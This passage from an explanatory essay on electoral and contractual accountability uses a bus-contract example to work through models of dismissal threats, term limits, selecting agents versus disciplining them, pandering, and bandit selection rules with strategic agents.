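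Dismissal is also a weaker threat if the firm can expect to return. Ferejohn compared a system with many competitors, where a defeated officeholder never comes back, with a two-party system, where the loser returns as soon as the winner fails. In the numerical example, the standard that a firm meets half the time falls from 0.52 to 0.34 if two firms take turns. Ferejohn advised voters to hold individual politicians responsible rather than parties, and never to re-elect someone who governed during a bad period. The bus council could do the same by barring a failed firm from future tenders, as long as it has other firms to choose from.

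Having many rivals helps a council that judges by results, but Aragonès and colleagues found that it makes promises harder to believe. Two rivals could agree to take turns in the job and do very little work. Ferejohn ruled this out by assuming that rivals cannot collude, which he thought plausible when there are many of them.

### Bad luck after good work

Ferejohn's agent sees the conditions before choosing its effort, so it never works hard and then loses its place anyway. Firms in the bus town are less fortunate, because one that services its engines still has a bad year one time in five. Suppose that all of them are opportunists and that the council renews the contract only after a good year. Let $p$ be the chance of a good year if the firm works and $q$ the chance if it shirks. Working costs $\kappa$ and raises the chance of renewal by $p-q$. A firm that always works values the contract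 at $V=(1-\kappa)/(1-\delta p)$, so it is willing to work if $\kappa\le\delta(p-q)V$, which simplifies to

$$\kappa\le\frac{\delta(p-q)}{1-\delta q}$$

With $p=0.8$, $q=0.4$ and $\delta=0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.56, so a firm will work as long as working costs it no more than 56% of what it earns in a year. If luck mattered more, so that $p$ was 0.6 and $q$ was 0.5, the limit would drop to 16%. Effort would then make less difference to whether the firm kept the contract, and the contract would be worth less because the firm would probably lose it soon anyway.

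The council cannot remove the luck, but it can base its decision on more than one year. In *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) let the principal use an agent's whole record. In each term the agent has either good or bad luck. With bad luck, it fails whatever it does. With good luck, the result equals its effort, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and each unit of effort lowers the agent's payoff by $c$. If $c$ is no larger than the discount factor $\delta$, the principal can get as much effort as possible by dismissing the agent after every failure. If $c$ is larger, a rule that considers only the latest term gets effort of no more than $\delta/c$.

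### Job security as a reward

When effort is that burdensome, the best rule treats agents according to their records. A new agent works under the harshest conditions and loses its job if it fails in its first term. Each success guarantees renewal and adds protection against future failures. A later failure either ends the agent's career or uses up some of that protection. After enough successes, the agent has the job permanently and stops working.

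Acharya and colleagues illustrate this with good luck in 80% of terms, $c=0.9$ and a discount factor of 0.85. Under the simple rule, an agent would make 94% of full effort whenever it had good luck. Under the best rule, a new agent makes full effort. According to their formulas, an agent that fails after one success has a 7% chance of keeping the job. The chance is 36% after four successes in a row and 83% after seven. After eight, it can no longer lose the job over a single failure. After eighteen in a row, it keeps the job permanently. The agent makes full effort in the first seventeen of these terms and about 80% effort in the last.

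A principal that cannot pay a bonus has little to offer a firm for good work except security, which allows the firm to stop working. The prospect of security makes the early years more valuable to the firm, so it works harder to keep the contract. The council gets this extra effort now, while the idle years come much later, if the firm lasts that long. A town with a lazy firm that nobody can remove may therefore have chosen its rule well at the start. Acharya and colleagues warn against inferring from an entrenched politician that voters were failing to hold him to account.

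A council in this position would be tempted to break its promise and hire a new firm, because the new firm would work hard. In the model, the council keeps its promise because, if it broke it, every later firm would do nothing and the council would replace each of them in turn. Acharya and colleagues accept that voters might find a way out of such an arrangement, so they also consider a principal that will not accept very poor prospects. The best rule for that principal limits job security, so that a good record still protects an agent but never makes it completely safe. With the numbers above, such a rule can leave voters better off than any rule that considers only the latest term, whatever has happened before.

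Outside job offers can also replace some of the idle years. If a successful bus manager can expect an offer from a big city, she has a reason to do well in the small town, and the town does not have to reward her with an easy life later. But a manager who expects to leave soon gains less from future job security. Offers help most when they go mainly to people who are still in post, because managers who are dismissed then lose the offer as well as the job.

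The model fits one broad pattern in political careers. US House members who sought re-election between 1946 and 1984 were most likely to lose after their first term, and Acharya and colleagues find largely similar patterns in Norway and Britain. They recognise that this is weak evidence for the theory, because experienced politicians may have more skill, more influence or more loyal supporters. Voters may also have removed the worst politicians early.

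### The last term

The threat of dismissal has no effect on an agent that is leaving anyway. Barro's politician restrains himself in every term except his last, when he takes as much as he can. Ferejohn argued that the problem would spread to earlier terms. Suppose a town allows no firm to run its buses for more than ten years. The firm will shirk in year ten, so the council would rather replace it after year nine, however well it has done. The firm foresees this and shirks in year nine as well, which gives the council a reason to replace it after year eight. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the firm has no reason to work in any year.

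Barro noticed a version of this conflict in a footnote. Voters would like to choose the candidate who intends to stay longest, but the more they consider this, the less they can reward past performance. Anyone who judges an agent only by its record will sometimes keep one that is about to stop trying.

If voters nevertheless keep their promise to re-elect, the damage is confined to the last term. Acharya and colleagues show that, under a two-term limit and when effort is burdensome, a first-term politician works as hard as under the best rule that considers only the latest term, while a second-term politician makes no effort. They conclude that a fixed term limit of any length prevents entrenchment less well than their cap on job security. *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, a survey by Duggan and Martinelli (2017), likewise finds that repeated elections make politicians responsive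 to voters under general conditions, but that term limits weaken this result.

An uncertain ending does much less harm than a known one. Suppose a bus firm has a 10% chance each year of closing for reasons unrelated to its performance. Its discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the standard it meets half the time falls only from 0.52 to 0.46. The firm never knows that it is in its last year, so the argument about year ten does not apply.

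When everyone knows the date the agent will leave, the principal needs a reward it can still withhold afterwards. Barro suggests a pension that depends on adequate performance in the final term, an idea he takes from Gary Becker and George Stigler's work on controlling law enforcers. A political party can similarly find good jobs for former officeholders who behaved well. Ferejohn avoids the problem by treating the competitors as parties that last indefinitely and discipline their own members, much as Alesina and Spear's parties do through transfers between generations.

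### When the principal is divided

So far the council has acted as one person. Ferejohn also found that voters could lose all control over an officeholder if each cares only about their own share of what the officeholder provides.

Suppose the town has five wards with one councillor each, and the firm needs three votes to keep its contract. Each councillor decides how good the service in her ward must be to win her vote. The firm can put its best buses wherever it likes, so it serves the three least demanding wards and neglects the other two. A neglected councillor does better by demanding slightly less than one of the favoured three, because a few good buses are better than none. The councillor she displaces then has the same reason to lower her demand. The councillors keep undercutting each other until all five demand nothing, and the firm keeps its contract without doing any work.

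A rival firm cannot help them. It could promise three wards an excellent service, but once it had the contract it would get the councillors to undercut each other in the same way. The result depends on majority voting. If the rule required all five votes, no councillor would need to undercut the others to get any service, but a single councillor could block a renewal.

Ferejohn's remedy is for everyone to judge the officeholder by the same aggregate measure. If all five councillors vote on punctuality across the whole town, the firm gains nothing by favouring particular wards, and the council regains the control a single principal would have. No councillor has to vote against her own interests, because a replacement firm would be no worse for her ward. Political scientists call this kind of voting "sociotropic", and Ferejohn thought his result might explain why many voters seem to respond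 more to the national economy than to their own finances.

The incumbent will still try to tempt individual councillors with favours. Ferejohn expected voters to see that such deals were not credible, but he left open how they would agree on a measure. Councillors from busy wards will want to count delayed passengers, while those from quiet wards will want to count late buses. If the council counts passengers, the firm can safely neglect any route that carries few people.

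## What changes when agents differ in quality

In Ferejohn's model all firms are the same, so the council loses nothing by carrying out its threat to dismiss one. If firms differ, dismissing one may leave the council with a worse firm. Suppose the current firm has the best mechanics in the county, but its buses ran late because the managers spent the maintenance money on themselves. The council is angry, but it renews the contract because it still expects this firm to do better next year than any replacement would. The managers spent the money because they knew the council would renew.

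Fearon described a conflict between "selecting good types" and "sanctioning poor performance", the two aims named in his chapter's subtitle. By election day, voters can no longer change what the incumbent did in office, so those who look ahead will choose the candidate they expect to serve them better from then on. They will punish a bad result only if doing so also gets them the better candidate, so the threat of punishment may not be credible just when the incumbent is most tempted to misbehave. Some readers conclude that elections cannot both discipline politicians and select good ones.

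Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, answer that reading in a footnote. Whether the two aims conflict depends on what makes a type good. If good types are the ones that work without any incentive, a bad result is evidence both that the agent shirked and that the agent is an opportunist. A principal that looks ahead will then see dismissing the agent as in its own interest, so the threat of dismissal is believable. They trace this point to a 1993 paper by Banks and Sundaram. The bus town's types are of this kind, but those at the firm with the excellent mechanics are not, because skill and laziness are separate traits there.

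The threat of replacement can work because agents differ in ability. Squintani presents a later model by Banks and Sundaram, from 1998, in which a principal may employ each agent for at most two periods and abler agents find effort easier. A good first result suggests that an agent is able and will do more in the second period than a less able one would, so the principal keeps agents whose first result reaches a cut-off. Agents of every ability therefore work harder in the first period than in the second. If all agents had the same ability, the threat would fail. A new agent trying to keep its job would always do more than an agent in its last period, so the principal would replace every agent after one period, and agents would have no reason to work harder in the first.

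### Two years in the bus town

Suppose the council hires a firm for one year, then renews the contract or replaces the firm for a second and final year. Opportunists always shirk in the second year, since nothing follows it. The council's outcome depends on how opportunists behave in the first year.

If they shirk in the first year too, that year goes well with probability 0.52, and the result tells the council something about the firm:

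$$P(\text{good type}\mid\text{good year})=\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.52}\approx0.46,\qquad P(\text{good type}\mid\text{bad year})=\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.48}=0.125$$

A new firm is a good type with probability 0.30, so the council keeps the incumbent after a good year and replaces it after a bad one. The second year then goes well with probability

$$0.52\times0.585+0.48\times0.52\approx0.554$$

where 0.585 is the chance of another good year from a firm that has just had one. Sorting has raised the chance of a good year by about three percentage points.

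If the threat of dismissal makes every firm work in the first year, the probability of a good first year is 0.80. But good types and opportunists now produce the same results, so their records don't help the council tell them apart. Any firm it picks for the second year is a good type with probability 0.30, so the chance of a good year drops back to 0.52.

Effort cost decides which of the two happens. Working costs an opportunist $\kappa$ and raises its chance of a second year, worth 1, by $p-q$. With a discount factor of 0.9 it works if

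$$\kappa\le\delta(p-q)=0.9\times0.4=0.36$$

The limit was 0.56 for a firm that could hold the contract indefinitely. It is lower here because the firm has only one more year to lose.

| What the council relies on | Year 1 | Year 2 | Expected good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that nobody enforces | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Review, effort costs more than 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.554 | 1.07 |
| Review, effort costs less than 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
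| Promises that a court enforces | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60, before enforcement costs |

Enforced promises are the best option if enforcing them costs less than the value of 0.28 good years. When effort is so costly that the review can't get any agent to make an effort and only sorts agents by quality, enforced promises are worth having at up to nearly twice that cost. The review beats unenforced promises in both cases, but by very little in the second.

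Fearon's argument reveals a weakness in the third row. If every firm worked in the first year, a bad year was bad luck, and the council has no reason to prefer a new firm. Even a small tender cost then makes the threat of replacement not credible, as it does with identical firms.

The threat survives in a weaker form. Suppose a tender costs the council as much as a one-point fall in the chance of a good year, and about 6.5% of opportunists shirk in the first year. A firm that has had a bad year is then a good type with probability 0.275. Replacing it raises the chance of a good second year by exactly one point, so the council is willing to replace it some of the time. If effort costs 0.18, replacing firms after half of all bad years is enough to make opportunists indifferent between working and shirking, so most can work while a few shirk. The first year goes well with probability 0.78. The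 threat is believable only because a few firms shirk despite it, but their shirking lowers the chance of a good first year by just two points.

Two years gives the council little time to benefit from sorting agents. Suppose instead that the first year is a trial and the second contract runs for nine years without another review. The council could expect 5.50 good years in all if opportunists shirked in the trial and 5.48 if they all worked in it, so it would slightly prefer them to shirk. But they will work in the trial at any $\kappa$ below 1, because being paid for nine years without working is well worth one year of effort. A larger reward for passing a trial gives opportunists more reason to work during it, so the council learns less about who they are.

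### When effort hides quality

Opportunists in this example spoil the record by deliberately copying good types, but the same trade-off can appear without any copying. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) assumes that politicians do not know their own quality, so all of them choose the same effort. Voters see a result that depends on effort, quality and luck, and they re-elect the incumbent if it suggests that she is more likely than the challenger to be of high quality.

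The effect of differences in quality depends on whether effort narrows or widens the gap between the results of high- and low-quality agents. For example, some politicians have better relationships with their civil servants than others. If the task is to check that civil servants do their jobs, extra checking helps a politician with a poor relationship more, because one with a good relationship can already count on them. Effort and quality are then substitutes, and the politicians' results look more alike the harder they all work. If the task is to design an ambitious reform, an extra hour of work achieves more for the politician whose staff will carry it out. Effort and quality are then complements, and hard work makes the difference between the politicians easier to see.

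Ashworth and colleagues prove that more effort makes results less informative about quality when the two are substitutes, and more informative when they are complements. With complements, stronger incentives help voters before the election and also after it. With substitutes, voters gain before the election and lose after it. They give an example in which the loss is larger:

| Effort | Result, low quality | Result, high quality | Gap |
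|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 39 | 1 |
| Medium | 35 | 37 | 2 |
| Lowest | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 60% of politicians are of high quality. After the election the winner has no incentive to make more than the lowest effort, so her quality matters a great deal. When the incumbent makes a medium effort, the expected first-term result is 36.2, and the second-term politician is of high quality with probability 0.76. When she makes a high effort, the expected first-term result rises to 38.6, but the probability falls to 0.69. Total welfare is about 63.7 with medium effort and 63.5 with high effort. The difference is small, even with the rather extreme values in the table. If nearly all politicians are good, or nearly all are bad, voters gain little from sorting them, and more effort is better overall.

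In the same model, voters who set a stricter standard for re-election are not necessarily getting more effort, which undermines a common way of measuring accountability. Effort also changes how much a given result reveals about a politician's quality, so voters who get more effort may demand less before they re-elect. The rules alone also don't determine how hard politicians work. Voters set their standard according to the effort they expect, and politicians choose their effort in response to that standard, so two towns with identical rules can end up with different levels of effort. Ashworth and colleagues show that this can happen however effort and quality combine, provided the politician has suitable preferences.

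### When the best candidate is the wrong choice

Reed and Cho (1998), in *A Comparison of Prospective and Retrospective Voting with Heterogeneous Politicians*, compared the two ways of choosing directly. They noted that researchers had long studied empirically which one voters use, but that little was known about the consequences of either. They found that the way voters choose can greatly affect their welfare. Electing the best candidate does not always maximise that welfare, and "myopic" voting is sometimes better than "farsighted" voting.

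The bus town shows one way this can come about. Suppose a firm arrives with such good references that the council puts the chance of its being a good type at 60%, while any replacement would come from the ordinary pool at 30%. Effort costs less than 0.36. If opportunists shirk and the first year goes badly, the council's estimate falls to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.6}=\frac13$$

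which is still better than 0.30. A council that looks ahead therefore keeps this firm whatever happens. An opportunist with good references knows that and shirks, so the council can expect 0.64 good years in each year, or 1.28 in total.

An ordinary firm from the pool would have given the council 1.32. Though less promising, it is the better hire because the council can believably threaten to dismiss it. If the council could bind itself to dismiss the promising firm after a bad year, it would do better still, with 0.80 in the first year and 0.616 in the second. A council that dismissed the firm in anger after every bad year would get the same result without binding itself, and the town would be better off even though the council would sometimes dismiss the better firm.

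In this example, a firm becomes too promising to dismiss once the council's estimate passes about 56%. Ashworth and colleagues likewise note that voters may keep an incumbent after bad news if she started out well ahead of the challenger. This is a drawback of careful prospective selection, because a council that learns more about its candidates before hiring is likely to choose a firm further ahead of the pool, which weakens its threat to dismiss that firm later. The council can limit the problem by keeping the runner-up available, since a threat to replace one excellent firm with another is easy to believe.

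The comparison builds on an earlier model by Reed (1994). In *A Retrospective Voting Model with Heterogeneous Politicians*, Reed added differences in quality to the models of Barro and Ferejohn, and found that voters usually face a tradeoff between getting the best performance out of a given politician and ensuring that only the best politicians hold office. When office is worth much more than other jobs, incumbents nearly always win, and long-serving incumbents perform worse on average than newer ones.

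Reed also found that voters can be worse off when politicians differ more. Squintani reports nearly the reverse for Banks and Sundaram's model, where the principal does better with a mixed pool than with identical agents, if both would perform equally well on average without supervision. The results probably differ because identical agents make no extra effort in Banks and Sundaram's model, whereas in Barro's and Ferejohn's models the threat of being voted out already motivates them, and differences between agents can weaken that incentive.

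### Looking good instead of doing good

In the models with identical firms, a more valuable contract got more work out of them. In *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, Duggan and Martinelli (2019) model politicians who prefer different policies and voters who see only a noisy result. A politician has at most two sensible options in the first term. He can stay close to the policy he prefers, which they call "taking it easy", or imitate someone better, which they call "going for broke". As office becomes more valuable, voters demand ever higher results, and those who go for broke meet the demand and almost always win. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, every type of politician does this, so voters re-elect nearly everybody and the election still disciplines politicians but no longer separates the better ones from the worse.

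This is good for voters if more is always better, but bad for them if the best amount is somewhere in the middle. A government might overstimulate the economy to show how well it could manage growth. A bus firm might run half-empty buses every two minutes, because only a keen firm would do so, and leave the town to pay for the fuel. The council may dislike this but still renew the contract, since the extra buses do suggest a keen firm. To discourage such displays, the council would have to commit in advance to ignoring them, which it can't do in this model.

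Duggan and Martinelli distinguish this from pandering, which Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts analysed in 2001 and Maskin and Tirole in 2004. An official who panders knows which decision is right but takes the one voters believe is right. In the version of Maskin and Tirole's model that Squintani presents, there are two possible decisions in each of two terms. Voters think that one of them, the popular one, is right with probability $p > 1/2$. The official knows which is right. With probability $r$ he wants what the voters want, and otherwise he wants the opposite. He gains $g$ from getting the policy he wants and $w$ from being in office, and he discounts future payoffs by a factor $\beta$.

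If $\beta(g+w)/g$ is greater than 1, keeping office is worth more to him than getting his way now. He takes the popular decision whatever he knows. The voters' welfare over the two terms is then

$$p+\beta r$$

Voters could have made both decisions themselves and got $(1+\beta)p$, or appointed an official they could never dismiss and got $(1+\beta)r$. One of these is always at least as good as electing an official who panders in his first term. In that term he adds nothing to the voters' own judgement and has no reason to learn the facts, since he would ignore them.

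With $p=0.7$, $r=0.75$ and $\beta=0.9$, the voters get 1.38 if the official panders and 1.43 if they can never dismiss him. If office is worth less than a ninth of $g$, an elected official follows his own judgement and the voters get 1.49. This is more than they get from an official they can't dismiss, because they can sort officials a little by whether they took the popular decision. Elections therefore help the voters here only when office is not worth too much to the official.

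That changes if voters can find out before the election which decision was right. Let $q$ now be the probability that they do. If $q\beta(g+w)/g$ is greater than 1, there is an equilibrium in which every official takes the right decision in his first term, including those who would prefer the wrong one. In the example, voters then get 1.68, more than under any other arrangement. The strong wish to stay in office that led officials to pander now leads them to take the right decision. They pandered because voters judged them by whether they agreed with them rather than by results. A council makes the same mistake if it renews a bus company's contract because it likes the new timetable, before the timetable has been tried.

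### What happens in the long run

Most models with both problems last for two periods or impose a two-term limit, so they are little help in working out whether a principal who keeps replacing agents ends up with a good one. Kartik and colleagues study this question using the model behind the bus town example. The principal is a series of voters, each of whom votes once and wants as much effort as possible in the current period. The voters treat all new politicians alike and judge each one only by his own record.

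The model turns on whether the threat of dismissal could keep an opportunist working in every period. Write $f_1(s)$ for the probability of result $s$ if the agent works, $f_0(s)$ for its probability if he shirks, and $v(s)\ge0$ for the value to him, per period, of the future that follows result $s$. It must be possible to choose these values so that

$$(1-\delta)(1-\kappa)+\delta\sum_s f_1(s)\,v(s)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)+\delta\sum_s f_0(s)\,v(s)$$

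which means that working pays at least as well as shirking. The left-hand side must also be at least as large as every $v(s)$, because the best reward a voter can offer is to keep the agent on the same terms. When a period can only go well or badly, the two requirements reduce to the earlier limit on $\kappa$ for a council that renews only after a good year, which was 0.56 in the bus town. The share of good types does not enter into it.

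The main theorem of Kartik and colleagues is that effort in every period, from the first period on, is impossible exactly when every equilibrium ends in permanent effort. If the burden of effort is low enough to meet the condition, everybody always works in some equilibria, but shirking recurs forever in others. If the burden is too high, opportunists shirk at least some of the time in every equilibrium, but every equilibrium also reaches a point after which whoever holds office works in every period.

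The second half is the surprising one, and it can be explained with a case where threats don't work. Let the discount factor be 0.5 and $\kappa$, the cost of working, be 0.5. Even a contract for life would be worth only 2 to an opportunist. Working raises his chance of keeping the contract by 0.4, but the gain comes a year later, so it is worth at most $0.5\times0.4\times2=0.4$, which is less than $\kappa$. Opportunists therefore always shirk, so results always carry information about a firm's type. A good year doubles the odds that the firm is a good type, and a bad year cuts them to a third. The council replaces a firm as soon as it looks worse than a new one.

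The council always dismisses an opportunist eventually, after 2.2 years on average. A good firm has a 54% chance of never being dismissed, because its good years usually build up a reputation that an occasional bad year cannot destroy. Most dismissals of good firms happen early, and 36% of good firms lose the contract through bad luck in their first two years. The council keeps about one new firm in six permanently. On average it tries five others first, which takes about twelve years, and after that the bus service is as good as it can be.

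When opportunists sometimes work, the general proof has to rule out the possibility that one of them imitates a good firm well enough to stay. If the council never replaced an opportunist, its estimate of that firm would eventually settle. The estimate could settle short of certainty only if the firm behaved just like a good one, since otherwise each year's result would keep changing it. But a firm that will never be replaced has no reason to behave like a good one. If the council instead became sure that the firm was an opportunist, and the firm shirked, the council would replace it. The council therefore replaces every opportunist eventually.

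Good firms have a chance of staying because hiring a new firm is always risky. When full effort is impossible, a new opportunist shirks with at least some minimum probability, so the council strictly prefers an incumbent with a high enough reputation. Kartik and colleagues show that a good firm can reach such a reputation and never lose it. Because the council has an endless supply of firms to try, it eventually finds a good firm that it keeps permanently.

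This works even when good types are very rare. If the tender is also cheap, a newly hired firm will almost certainly shirk, so the council has little reason to replace anyone. But each opportunist eventually builds up such a bad record that even a poor gamble on a new firm looks better.

### How a town can get stuck

When effort is only a small burden, the council can get full effort from the first year, but it can also end up in a worse equilibrium. In a version of the one that Kartik and colleagues construct, with $\kappa=0.3$, a discount factor of 0.9 and free tenders, a new opportunist works with probability one half. After a first good year it works every year until it has a bad one, and then it would shirk if the council kept it. The council dismisses any firm that has a bad year after a good one. If a firm has had only bad years, the council dismisses it with a probability of about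 40%.

The council dismisses a firm that has a good year and then a bad one, even though the firm is more likely than average to be a good type. The good year raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.36, and the bad year leaves it unchanged, because both types were working and the bad result was luck. Dismissal is still rational because an opportunist would shirk next year, so the firm would work with probability only 0.36, compared with 0.65 for a new firm. The opportunist would shirk because it expects the council to dismiss it, so each side's expectation justifies the other's behavior.

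Good firms lose their contracts this way as often as the opportunists working beside them, and the town never settles on one. The town has a good year about 77% of the time, compared with 80% if everyone always worked. This three-point loss is permanent, and it is larger in other versions. Kartik and colleagues show that every equilibrium without eventual full effort involves dismissing some agents with better than average reputations. They therefore warn that when governments readily replace civil servants to prevent entrenchment, the high turnover can itself cause poor work.

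The theorem guarantees a good eventual outcome when effort is costly, but a principal would be wrong to prefer costly effort for that reason. The stuck town, where effort is cheap, has good years 77% of the time, while a town with costly effort can spend a decade at about 52% before it finds its firm.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if some politicians are good types. If every politician is an opportunist, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody ever works. Adding bad types who always shirk doesn't weaken the guarantee, since voters eventually remove them too. The good types don't have to be perfect, but voters can't get more effort from the politician they settle on than he is willing to make.

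Replacing an agent must also be easy. In an earlier model by Myerson, voters can be stuck with an opportunist forever because good types are too rare to make searching for one worthwhile. Kartik and colleagues also assume that no dismissed agent returns and that the pool never runs out. They suspect that the guarantee would still hold if voters could bring back former incumbents, but they have no proof. If the pool were finite, the guarantee would require it to contain at least one good type, and a small town with three bus firms in reach cannot count on that.

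The assumption that voters look only at the current period is harder to judge. It suits a large electorate that cannot coordinate a long-term plan, or ministers who supervise civil servants but expect to be gone in a few years. It is less suited to a town council that intends to be there in twenty years. Kartik and colleagues could not establish whether effort becomes permanent in all equilibria, or even in some, when the condition fails and a single principal plans ahead. Such a principal might dismiss a good agent for strategic reasons, so reputations may never rise high enough to be safe.

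Finally, the agent has to stay. If incumbents retire or die, no town keeps its good firm forever, and effort can't become permanent once the condition fails. The loss depends on how long firms last compared with how long the council takes to find a good one. In the example where opportunists always shirk, if 10% of firms close each year for unrelated reasons, a good type holds the contract about 60% of the time in the long run. If only 1% close each year, the share rises to about 92%. A change of owner has the same effect as a closure if the new owner's type is a fresh draw from the pool.

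## Selection rules that need no prior knowledge of the agents

So far the council has known the share of good types in the pool and the odds of a good year. Real councils rarely know either. But a council that faces the same choice many times can follow a rule whose guarantee holds whatever these figures are.

### Learning which firm to use

Suppose five firms are available and the council chooses one each week to run the buses. It sees how the chosen firm did, but not how the other four would have done. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines also learns only about the one he plays. A bandit algorithm is a rule that uses past results to make the next choice, or to set the odds of choosing each firm. It has to try unpromising firms often enough to find out whether they are better than they look,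 without wasting too many weeks on them.

The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between what the best single agent would have produced over $T$ rounds and what the principal got:

$$\text{regret}=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{i,t}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{I_t,t}$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s result in round $t$ and $I_t$ is the agent chosen. If the best firm would have had 80 good weeks out of 100 and the council got 71, the council's regret is 9. With a fixed number of agents, the standard algorithm EXP3 keeps regret over $T$ rounds to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary picks the results. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

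If one of the five firms is a good type, such an algorithm will eventually bring the council close to 80% good weeks or better, whatever the other four do. There is an 83% chance that five firms drawn from the bus town's pool include at least one good type. The council must be able to rehire a firm it has dropped, which the voters in Kartik and colleagues' model cannot do.

If all five firms are opportunists, low regret may do little for the council. The firms can all shirk every week, which leaves the council with 40% good weeks and almost no regret, because no firm did better. Regret is measured against what the firms actually did, not what they would have done under a different rule.

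### The endowment and its fund managers

*Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) uses a benchmark that does take this into account. In its example, a college endowment chooses one of several fund managers or an index fund in each round. It pays the chosen manager a fixed share, say 10%, of the amount by which he beats the index. The manager chooses an effort level between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of effort costs him at least as much as the one before. The return depends on his effort and on market conditions, which can follow any pattern. The endowment sees only the return of the manager it chose.

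The benchmark is what the endowment would have earned by giving the best manager the same contract for all $T$ rounds, given how he would have behaved if his job were safe. Policy regret is the shortfall against this benchmark. An algorithm is monotone if a better result never lowers an agent's chance of being chosen again. Collina and colleagues prove that a monotone algorithm with ordinary regret of at most $R(T)$ also has policy regret of at most $R(T)$.

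The proof depends on competition for future work. Suppose effort $a$ produces an expected excess return of $a$ and costs the manager $0.1a^2$. With a guaranteed contract he maximises $0.1a-0.1a^2$, so he chooses $a=0.5$ and gains 0.025 per round. Now suppose that one more round follows, and that each unit of effort raises his chance of being hired for it by 0.4. He then maximises

$$0.1a-0.1a^2+0.4\times0.025\,a$$

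and chooses $a=0.55$.

Under a monotone rule, a manager never works less than he would in a guaranteed job. If he did, a little more effort would be worth it for today's pay alone, and it could only help his chance of future work. Each manager's record under competition is therefore at least as good as it would have been in a guaranteed job. So an endowment that does nearly as well as the best actual record also does nearly as well as the best manager would have done in a guaranteed job.

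### A better result must never hurt

A lottery between two bus firms, A and B, shows what monotonicity requires. Each firm starts with one ticket, and a good week doubles the tickets of the firm that ran the buses. Suppose A wins the first draw, B the second and A the third, and weeks 2 and 3 are good. The table compares A's chance of winning the fourth draw after a good first week with its chance after a bad one.

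| After week | A's chance if week 1 was good | A's chance if week 1 was bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |

The good first week helps A after every later week, so the lottery is monotone. But it does not have low regret, because a worse firm that is lucky early can collect so many tickets that the better one is rarely chosen again.

A council could easily adopt a rule that isn't monotone. Suppose it keeps a firm only if the firm's punctuality score rises from one year to the next. A firm that scores 60% and then 80% keeps its contract, while one that scores 90% and then 80% loses it. The second firm would have kept its contract if it had run enough late buses in the first year to score below 80%.

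Some well-known algorithms have the same fault. Collina and colleagues tested one, by Blum and Mansour, on a sequence of 100 rounds with three options. When they improved the first option's result in round 1 and changed nothing else, its chance of being chosen in round 100 fell from 1.15% to 1.14%. The drop is tiny, but it means the proof no longer applies.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee needs payment by results, which the earlier models excluded. An opportunist with a guaranteed contract and a flat fee does no work, so a guarantee of matching the best opportunist would be useless. But under a contract that pays a share of the result, a manager who trails the index may have to pay the endowment, and few managers would sign one. Collina and colleagues instead have the endowment keep a running balance for each manager, settle it after the last round and forgive any debt.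 Forgiving debts could encourage managers to take less care, so the endowment needs a stricter algorithm that drops managers who keep losing before they owe much. The managers also have to wait until the end for all their pay.

The endowment must also announce its algorithm and stick to it. MonoBandit, the algorithm that Collina and colleagues construct, picks a manager at random in a small share of rounds and learns from those trials. Trustees would therefore sometimes have to give money to a manager they believed was worse, and explain this to the college.

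With $k$ managers, the policy regret of one version of MonoBandit is at most

$$2\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

Returns lie between $-1$ and 1. With two managers, the bound on the average shortfall per round falls below 0.1 only after about 440,000 rounds, or 1,200 years of daily decisions. This is a worst case, and the actual shortfall may be much smaller. Anyone can run the procedure, but its guarantee doesn't help a council that awards one contract a year.

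The theorem also assumes an equilibrium in which managers respond to market conditions but not to each other's behaviour. This assumption rules out threats and collusion, which can be very damaging. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists, but not that managers will reach it.

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a principal who uses the selection rule EXP3 can end up with nothing. In its example, one agent produces 1 per round when chosen and the other 0.8, and each decides how much to pass on to the principal and keeps the rest. The better agent could win nearly every round by passing on slightly more than 0.8, but would then keep only about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, EXP3 chooses them about equally often, and they keep 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average, which both prefer. If the principal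 starts to favour one of them, the other can pass on its full output until the split is even again.

Braverman and colleagues prove that every low-regret algorithm is vulnerable to some arrangement of this kind, even if the agents see only whom the principal chooses. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for agents who can talk to each other. These results show only that such arrangements exist, and agents may not find them, but a principal with two or three long-standing suppliers should worry about the risk.

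Braverman and colleagues propose a remedy that combines a promise with a record. The principal asks each agent how much it can produce on average and pays it according to the accuracy of its answer. The principal then gives the remaining rounds to the agent that reported the highest average, on condition that it hands over the second-highest reported average every round. If the agent fails once, the principal never uses it again. In the example, the principal gets about 0.8 per round. In general, no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best agent's output.

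This procedure is simple enough to use, but it assumes that abilities never change, and an agent may have to cover the shortfall from a bad round itself. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) addresses the second problem, showing that a principal can make honest reporting every agent's best strategy by gradually eliminating agents and paying bonuses.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

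All these rules assume that the principal can tell a good result from a bad one. This is harder when the agent sells forecasts. Suppose the council pays a forecaster to give the chance of ice on the roads each morning. If he says 70% and there is no ice, he may still have been right.

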